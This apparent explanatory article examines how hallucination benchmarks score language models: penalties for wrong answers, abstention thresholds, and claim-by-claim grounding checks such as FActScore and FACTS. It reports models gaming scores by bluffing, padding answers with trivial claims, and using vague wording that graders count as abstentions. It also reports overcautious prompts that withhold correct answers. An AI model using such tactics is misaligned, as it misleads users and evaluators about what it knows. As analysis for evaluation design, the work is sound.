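Under right-or-wrong marking, an abstention and a wrong answer both score 0, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The paper proves that this holds whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, as long as some answer could be correct.

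In the 2026 *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same team tested two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told that only correct answers count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. So GPT-5-mini scored lower in the ordinary test because it abstained more often, not because it had less knowledge.

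Kalai and colleagues also explain why models often have to guess. A base model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has to memorise each one. In a simplified setting, they prove that a well-calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Later training can reduce these errors, partly by teaching the model to abstain, but abstaining lowers its accuracy score on leaderboards.

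To find out how common such marking is, they examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Nine mark answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge score replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. A bluff could therefore score higher than an honest "I don't know" here too.

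The ten benchmarks are a selection of influential tests, not a random sample, and abstaining makes sense in only some of them. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas. A model can fail at this, but the task doesn't require a fact that the model might not know.

### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. Answering is worthwhile when its expected score is above zero:

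$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold $t$. Solving for the penalty gives the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

At a threshold of 75%, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

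The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the 2026 paper uses 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%, so a model that was 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, even though the instructions were to abstain.

An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ turns this scale into the one with negative marks, so the best decisions are the same under both.

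India's JEE entrance exam, earlier versions of the American SAT and many tests for hallucination have used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the scoring rule, which they call an open rubric, and that existing mainstream benchmarks should adopt it.

### Should mainstream benchmarks change?

The argument for changing the main benchmarks, instead of adding new ones, is that developers choose data, training methods and models based on a few headline scores. A separate hallucination test has little influence if most of the other tests reward guessing. Better models or web search won't make the problem disappear, because some questions have no findable answer and right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing on those.

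Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt matters because it lets a model adjust how readily it guesses. One model could then, in principle, do best under every penalty. When the penalty is unstated, its size determines whether a model that guesses often outscores one that guesses rarely.

One test of these incentives applied a simple method of reducing hallucinations to four models. Each model answers every SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. Each cell in the table shows the average score per question before and after adding this check.

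| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

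Under ordinary accuracy, the check lowered every model's score, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the check raised every score whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile. Even without the check, all four models scored higher under the penalty when the prompt mentioned it.

The gains in the "accuracy, rule stated" column are less informative because they come from a different procedure. The prompt there forbids abstaining, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. This would probably have improved accuracy with the rule unstated too.

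One objection to the proposal is that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to be careful only when a prompt looks like an exam with penalties. Kalai and colleagues accept that ordinary prompts are more realistic. They also accept that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained is crude, because a useful reply may be a hedged guess or a question to the user.

Penalties can also make hard benchmarks less informative. When the 2026 paper was written, all reported scores on Humanity's Last Exam were below 30%. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, a model that answers everything and gets 30% right scores −40 out of 100, while a model that leaves every question blank scores 0. If most models learned to leave most questions blank, their scores would show little about how their abilities differ. When a program can easily check code or mathematics, a wrong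 attempt may do almost no harm, and a penalty would discourage useful attempts.

It is also unclear how much hallucination comes from benchmark marking. Guessing mathematically raises expected scores under right-or-wrong marking, but whether leaderboards sustain hallucination depends on how developers respond to them. OpenAI says in *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Its release of GPT-5-mini, which abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions, shows that a developer can accept lower accuracy in return for fewer errors.

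### AA-Omniscience: a leaderboard with a penalty

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, already penalizes wrong answers. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Partial answers and refusals count as zero. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, and answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%.

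The leaderboard also reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, defined as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, so a model that declined every question would have scored within five points of the leader. The current leaders score ten times as high, even though version 1.1, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy.

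| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The Claude net scores are for the "max" setting, and "xhigh" is another setting of the same model. Net scores on the public and private questions are almost identical on average, so there is little sign that models have memorised the public ones.

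The three measures rank different models first. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so about 22% of its responses must be wrong (68 − 46). Its hallucination rate is the wrong share of the 32% of responses that were not correct, which is 22/32, or roughly 69%. Of the 90% of questions it answered fully, it got 22/90, or 24%, wrong.

By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. The next table shows how the two models would rank under other penalties if their answers stayed the same.

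| Model | Correct | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon switch order at a penalty of about 0.5. Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who can easily spot or undo a wrong answer, but Gemini 4 Carbon is better for someone who loses more than half as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

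The hallucination rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because a model can have a low rate without being useful. A very small model once had the lowest rate. The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a model that can answer few questions correctly can still do well by declining nearly all the others. If it gets 5 of 100 questions right and 3 wrong, and declines the rest, its hallucination rate is 3/95, or about 3%, but its net score is only 2. Conversely, a model that answers every question has a rate of 100% even if it makes just one mistake. The current leader on this measure, Gemini 4 Argon, is not in the top three by net score, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%.

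### Do models follow a stated penalty?

An open rubric works only if models respond to the stated rule, and most studies have found that they do so weakly or not at all. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and science. The prompts allowed abstention and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

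Rarely abstaining can be reasonable at the lower penalties. A model that gets 90% of questions right, and can't predict which ones it will miss, should answer them all at a penalty of 5, where the confidence threshold for answering is 83%. At a penalty of 100, the threshold is 99%, and answering everything would score 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question. The models still hardly ever abstained at that penalty.

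In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a framework called RiskEval and also found that several leading models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for wrong answers made frequent abstention the best strategy. The models' stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* that rewarding abstention has much more effect than penalizing errors. They tested GPT-5 mini on questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, and told it the payoff for each outcome. Whenever the model abstained, they made it guess to see whether it would have been right. The table shows how many wrong answers the abstentions prevented and how many correct answers the model still gave.

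| Correct / wrong / abstain | Confidence needed to answer | Wrong answers prevented | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never worthwhile | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty for wrong answers a hundredfold had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. It did respond to a higher reward for abstaining, but not as much as maximising the score would require. With 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, a model that maximised its score would never answer.

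*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. It covers 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and some larger models. Moon stated thresholds from 50% upwards using Kalai and colleagues' wording, and in some prompts added "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of 500 factual questions on which models abstained.

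| Model | Rule only, at 50 / 75 / 90% | With the extra line, at 50 / 75 / 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small versions | 24 / 20 / 19 | 93 / 91 / 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 / 70 / 68 | 97 / 97 / 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 / 4 / 3 | 82 / 76 / 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 / 17 / 19 | 63 / 66 / 66 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 / 67 / 66 | 79 / 80 / 80 |

The extra line raised the average abstention rate at the 75% threshold from 20% to 91%. But when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the average rate fell by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it, when it should have risen. An evaluator who looked only at the 91% might conclude that the models were following the rule.

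Moon also checked individual questions. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should not answer it at 90%, unless the threshold itself changes how sure it is. Without the extra line, 13.5% of questions on average showed this kind of inconsistency, and 40% did for one version.

This might be because the models don't know how likely their answers are to be correct, so in another test Moon told them. A model told 80% should answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Qwen3-14B did much better, at 0.46, but how often it abstained on its own answers still barely changed with the threshold.

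The four larger models in the *Nature* paper did abstain more as the threshold rose, so size or better training may help. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by leaving every question blank. None of these studies tested the models that now lead AA-Omniscience.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Models' confidence gives some usable indication of when they are likely to be wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence helped predict when they would abstain, even after allowing for a separate, calibrated measure of confidence. The two measures correlated only weakly (0.3 to 0.4), so neither fully explains abstention.

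A developer can therefore ask the model how confident it is and let an ordinary program decide whether to show the answer. According to Moon, this improved scores in the RiskEval study. In Moon's own version, each model answered every question, then judged in a new chat whether the answer was correct. A correction learned from questions with known answers turned that judgment into a probability, and the program showed only answers whose probability was above the threshold.

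At a threshold of 50%, the 12 small versions then answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. At 75% they answered 17% and got 82% right, and at 90% they answered 4% and got 89% right. The program makes the number of answers fall as the threshold rises, whatever the model does. At 50% the program also scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of.

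The correction has to be learned from questions similar to the ones it will be used on. When Moon learned it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and applied it to PopQA at a 75% threshold, it let through so many wrong answers that the score was worse than abstaining on every question.

### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into the training reward instead of the prompt. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the penalty. They trained separate versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics, each with a different penalty. The last two columns of the table show the results scored with two penalties.

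| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and lost only one correct answer per hundred questions. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers per hundred, but also about 25 correct ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about seven times as much harm as a correct one does good.

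Stronger penalties can fail by teaching a model to abstain on every question. This happened when the researchers trained another small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but this had fallen to 10% by step 300.

A single model that adjusts to any stated penalty would be more practical than a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

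Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, but the skill did not carry over well to other thresholds. The model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds corrected this order. But both models' caution was easy to undo. At a threshold of 75%, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made them answer more than 90% of the questions, up from 1% for the model trained on two thresholds and 5% for the one trained on four.

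### What does caution cost?

Zong and colleagues found that simply telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain can make them abstain too often. With this instruction, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the PopQA questions. GPT-5 mini answered 29% and withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right.

The I-CALM prompt asks for a confidence estimate, states payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With it, GPT-5 mini withheld only 19% of its correct answers. Whether this is an improvement depends on how heavily errors are penalized, as the scores per 100 questions show.

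| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Correct | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 45 | −6 | −110 |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 36 | 16 | −24 |

At a penalty of 1, the two cautious prompts are equally good. At higher penalties, the one that seems to abstain too much is better. Even under the scoring rule in its own prompt, the I-CALM version averaged 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining.

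I-CALM's advantage over other methods also varied between models. Zong and colleagues report that, on average, it separated right from wrong answers 28.7% better than the strongest alternative that answered the same number of questions. Most of that average gain comes from Llama, which improved by 78%. GPT-5 mini did about 8% worse with I-CALM than with a simple cut-off on its stated confidence.

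No single threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for a lift. An evaluator can avoid choosing one by publishing the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can calculate the score for any penalty. These percentages still describe only how the model behaved under the test's prompt, and could change if the prompt stated a different marking rule.

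Abstentions are hard to count accurately because models often hedge instead of declining outright. In Moon's tests, an AI grader counted 20% of one model's replies as abstentions, while a simple program that looked for a refusal in the first sentence counted 1%. With a penalty of 3, a reply marked "abstained" instead of "wrong" scores 3 points higher, so a model could gain a lot from vague wording that a lenient grader accepts as an abstention.

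Abstaining too often does less harm when another model can take over the question. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics problem first to the model trained with a penalty of 10, then passed it to the next most cautious model each time one abstained. With all five models, the chain answered 90.0% of problems correctly and needed an average of 1.58 attempts, but about 10% of its answers were wrong. Leaving out the model trained without a penalty reduced wrong answers to 6.9% and correct ones to 88.5%, and the chain abstained on the remaining 4.6%.

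## How can a score check that an answer rests on its sources?

A program can mark a short answer against a key, but a long answer may make dozens of claims, and no key lists them all. Evaluators therefore split the long answer into claims and check each one against a source. This catches invented details that a hurried reader would miss. But automatic checkers still pass many ungrounded answers, and a model can raise most scores based on these checks without becoming more useful, for example by saying very little or adding obvious facts.

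### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most checks follow four steps, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out formally:

1. A language model splits each sentence into claims that someone could verify.
2. A search tool looks for evidence on each claim, for example in Wikipedia or on the web.
3. Another model compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported or not supported.
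4. A program combines the labels into a score for the whole answer.

The method became popular through *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which tested three systems on biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the source. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. The researchers' score is claim precision, the share of an answer's claims that the source supports:

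$$\text{claim precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Human checkers found a precision of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the biographies' subjects became more obscure. The checking cost $4 per biography.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, restates the score's assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source never contradicts itself. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly fit these assumptions, but many other requests and sources don't.

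### Claim precision and F1@K

Claim precision doesn't penalize omissions. Min and colleagues found that facts became less accurate towards the end of an answer, so a model can raise its precision by stopping early. The score also excludes biographies that a model declines to write.

SAFE, a 2024 checker that looks claims up with a web search, adds a measure of recall, meaning how much an answer covers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the difficulty: for an open question, nobody can list every fact that an ideal answer should contain. SAFE instead uses a fixed number of supported claims, *K*, at which an answer counts as complete. If $S$ of an answer's $n$ claims have support, then

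$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The table shows some invented answers at *K* = 20.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 15 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 20 claims, all supported | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
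| 40 claims, 34 supported | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The three-claim answer ties for first place on precision alone. It comes last on F1@20, but the answer with six unsupported claims then scores higher than one whose 15 claims are all supported.

F1@K also rewards some guessing. As long as an answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(n+K)$. Adding a claim with probability $p$ of being supported then raises the expected score if

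$$p > \frac{S}{n+K}$$

which is half the current score. For an answer with 10 claims, all supported, the threshold is 10/30, or 33%. It can never exceed 50%, so a model trained on F1@K has a reason to include claims that are more likely wrong than right until it reaches *K*.

The score therefore depends heavily on how an evaluator sets *K*. *VERISCORE* (2024), which adopts SAFE's formula, uses the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to that kind of request. If the models all became wordier and the median rose from 20 to 40, the score of an unchanged answer with 20 supported claims would fall from 1.00 to 0.67. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) avoids this problem in tasks where the model must include every claim from a supplied list, because *K* is the length of that list.

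### Citation precision and recall

When an answer has citations, an evaluator can check whether they support the statements they are attached to. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures for this. Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

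A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites two pages that each support half of it, the second cites an irrelevant page, and the third has no citation. Only the first of the three sentences has full support, so recall is 33%. Two of the three citations count, so precision is 67%.

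A model could raise recall by attaching dozens of links to every sentence, but most would be irrelevant and would lower precision. Citing only its safest sentence could raise precision but would lower recall. Liu and colleagues combine the two measures with the same formula as F1, which gives 44% in the example.

Their human annotators checked four search engines on 1,450 queries in early 2023. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Those products are long out of date, but citations still need checking, because voters in *Search Arena* rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

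### FACTS: one ungrounded claim fails the answer

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark gives a model a document and a request, and instructs it to use only that document. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, describe 1,719 such prompts, about half of them private. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law, and average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. Annotators wrote the requests, which include requests to answer questions, summarize and rewrite text, but no creative writing or mathematics.

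FACTS Grounding passes an answer only if every claim that needs support has it, rather than averaging over claims. This strict rule suits a user who can't tell which claim is invented, but it favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being grounded, a five-claim answer passes 90% of the time and a 40-claim answer only 45%.

To stop models from scoring well with vague but grounded answers, AI judges also screen out answers that don't properly address the request. For example, if a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, the answer that it "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" fails because it is useless, even though it is fully grounded.

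In the first version, the screen lowered average scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. An answer failed only if all three judges rejected it, and the judges were probably too lenient. In a test on 450 answers, each judge alone seems to have missed 63–81% of the inadequate ones. The published table doesn't specify which class was the one to detect, so this range is an interpretation, but the screen's small effect on scores is consistent with it.

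*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) made Grounding one of four tests. Parametric has short factual questions that a model must answer from memory, Search lets the model use a search engine, and Multimodal has questions about images. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 of the examples. Kaggle, a data science platform, holds the private ones and runs the tests. The table shows the percentage of accurate answers for six of the 15 models.

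| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 | 50.4 |

Grounding and factual knowledge are different abilities. o3 answered nearly twice as many questions correctly from memory as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its answers passed the grounding test only about half as often. The average score hides this difference. That average also includes two tests, Parametric and Search, that still reward guessing because they use plain accuracy.

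The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.2 as the leader on Grounding, with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader on the full suite, with an average of 67.7%, as of 25 March 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had a higher average in December, so the two sets of results may not be directly comparable.

### How often are automatic checkers wrong?

Splitting an answer into claims is the more reliable part. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer. Another 13 (3.2%) made no sense on their own, for example because they contained an unexplained "he". *VetScore* (2026), a checker for veterinary answers, had problems with 11 of 120 passages (9%), but correcting them changed the average score by 0.006.

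Judging support is much harder. Cheng and colleagues compared the two current FACTS Grounding judges with human labels on 320 answers. Their published precision and recall figures imply these counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers failed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 (51%) | 42 of 252 (17%) | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 (32%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | 72% |
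| Passing every answer | 68 of 68 (100%) | 0 of 252 (0%) | 79% |

The researchers chose their judges by macro-F1, which gives the grounded and ungrounded classes equal weight, rather than by accuracy. Most of the answers were grounded, so a judge that passed every answer would have had the highest accuracy.

These errors shrink the differences between models' scores on the leaderboard. A model's Grounding score is the average of the two judges' verdicts. If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, a model with only grounded answers would score about 78%, and a model with no grounded answers would score about 42%. A true difference of 10 points would then appear as less than 4, and the leader's 76.2% would be close to the maximum.

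The error rates must differ somewhat between models, though, since o3 scored only 36.2%. The screen for inadequate answers may account for some of that gap, and the judges may also mark down some writing styles more than others. In the first version of the benchmark, models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. That version used judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the current panel has no Anthropic judge.

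Citation checks have similar problems. The automatic checker in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) agreed with people on 85.1% of judgements for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision. When it flagged a citation as irrelevant, it was wrong a third of the time, mainly because it couldn't detect partial support.

An automatic score can be accurate overall even when the checker labels many individual claims wrongly. Min and colleagues report that their automatic version of FActScore came within 2 percentage points of the human score. But if a checker wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others, the total doesn't change. A score like this may be good enough for ranking models, but not for identifying which sentences a reader should distrust.

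Splitting claims more finely doesn't always help either. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found large gains from splitting when each smaller claim had its own matching evidence and a reliable label. Splitting helped less, and sometimes made the final verdict worse, when there was evidence only for the original claim or the labels were unreliable.

### Padding with trivial or repeated claims

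Once an answer has *K* supported claims, its F1@K depends only on precision, so adding a claim that is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim raises the expected score. For example, the answer with 34 of 40 claims supported could add 40 obvious truths, such as that the subject of a biography was born and had parents. Its precision would rise from 0.85 to 0.925 and its F1@20 from 0.92 to 0.96, although the six unsupported claims would still be there. Repeating one true claim 40 times would have the same effect unless the checker merged the duplicates.

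FActScore offers some protection against padding because it penalizes claims that are irrelevant to the request, but a trivial fact about the right person still counts as relevant. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds a list of reference facts from documents retrieved for the question, then measures how much of the list an answer covers, weighting each fact by its importance. Repeating a claim does not increase coverage. Padding can still raise precision, however, so an evaluator who combines precision with coverage would also have to merge duplicate claims and give trivial ones little weight.

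### True claims without a source

A grounding check fails a claim that its source doesn't mention, even if the claim is true. A biography written by Perplexity correctly said that the writer Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Annotators marked this as unsupported because the fact was in Wikipedia's article about the newspaper, not the one about Arbore. A wider search would fix this case, but when the source doesn't contain the fact at all, the evaluator has to decide whether a correct answer from memory deserves credit.

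*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tests three commercial systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning they search a customer's documents and answer from what they find. Each system received the same 1,000 documents and answered 1,000 factual questions three times. A correct answer scored 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4, so answering raises a system's expected score only when it is more than 80% confident.

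While checking the collection, the researchers found that the documents did not contain the answers to 18 questions. They kept these questions as a test, and any answer to one of them scored −4, even if it was correct.

| System | Correct, all questions | Correct when it answered | Gap questions answered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.86 |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.79 |
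| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.77 |

Gemini ranks first on plain accuracy, but OpenAI ranks first once the penalty is included. OpenAI would still lead without the special rule for gap questions, by 0.87 to 0.85. Only eighteen questions in a thousand are gap questions, too few to affect the average much, so the share of them answered is more informative as a separate figure.

The ungrounded answers were also much less reliable. Gemini got 33 of its 53 answers to gap questions right (62%), compared with 97% overall. Even if correct answers had earned the usual point, those 53 answers would have averaged −0.89. Results should be worse on private documents, according to do Rosario and colleagues, because a model has no correct answers to recall, but they didn't test this.

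The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, though their product came last on the main score and they published their logs. The comparison was also uneven, because the OpenAI and Gemini systems received an instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer and CustomGPT.ai's did not. That instruction makes Gemini's tendency to answer anyway more striking, but Gemini ran on a smaller Flash model with minimal reasoning. The study had only 18 gap questions, too few to separate OpenAI from CustomGPT.ai on this measure.

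Declining to answer can also be a mistake. CustomGPT.ai abstained on 11% of all questions, and nearly all of those had an answer in the documents. In most of these cases, its search had returned nothing. Retrieving a source does not guarantee a correct answer either. Outside the gap questions, at least 98% of the wrong answers from Gemini and CustomGPT.ai came with retrieved material.

*ERA* (2026), by contrast, favors correct answers from memory. It trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, covering four situations. If the model knows the answer but the search returns nothing useful, the preferred answer is the correct one and the rejected answer is "I don't know". Abstaining is preferred only when neither the model's memory nor the documents contain the answer.

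The better rule depends on the product. Someone asking a general question probably wants the correct answer wherever it comes from, but a lawyer asking what a contract says needs to know that the answer comes from it. An evaluator can serve both by labelling claims that the document contradicts separately from claims that it doesn't mention, as in one prompt that Jacovi and colleagues tested. Publishing a rate for each would let readers decide how much the unmentioned claims matter.

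### False sources and misleading selection

A model can also get full marks for repeating a source's mistake, such as the misprinted year in the museum example. FACTS Grounding allows this by design, since it requires a model to follow the document even where the document conflicts with what the model learned in training.

Checking against a larger source reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In one case, a table in a Wikipedia article showed that a producer had won a single award for the film *Kick*, while the article's text mentioned various awards and cited a news story that didn't support that claim. A second, separate check is a better safeguard. The judge in FACTS Multimodal fails an answer that contradicts the image, a list of facts written by people, or common knowledge. An evaluator of document-based answers could likewise publish separate scores for agreement with the document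 and agreement with independent sources.

Misleading selection is harder to catch, because every claim in the answer may be true and grounded. Suppose someone asks about a painkiller, and the reference facts are a dangerous interaction, the maximum dose, how fast it works and its brand names. An answer that gives only the last two has a precision of 100% and covers half of the facts. If the facts have weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the answer covers only 20% of the total weight.

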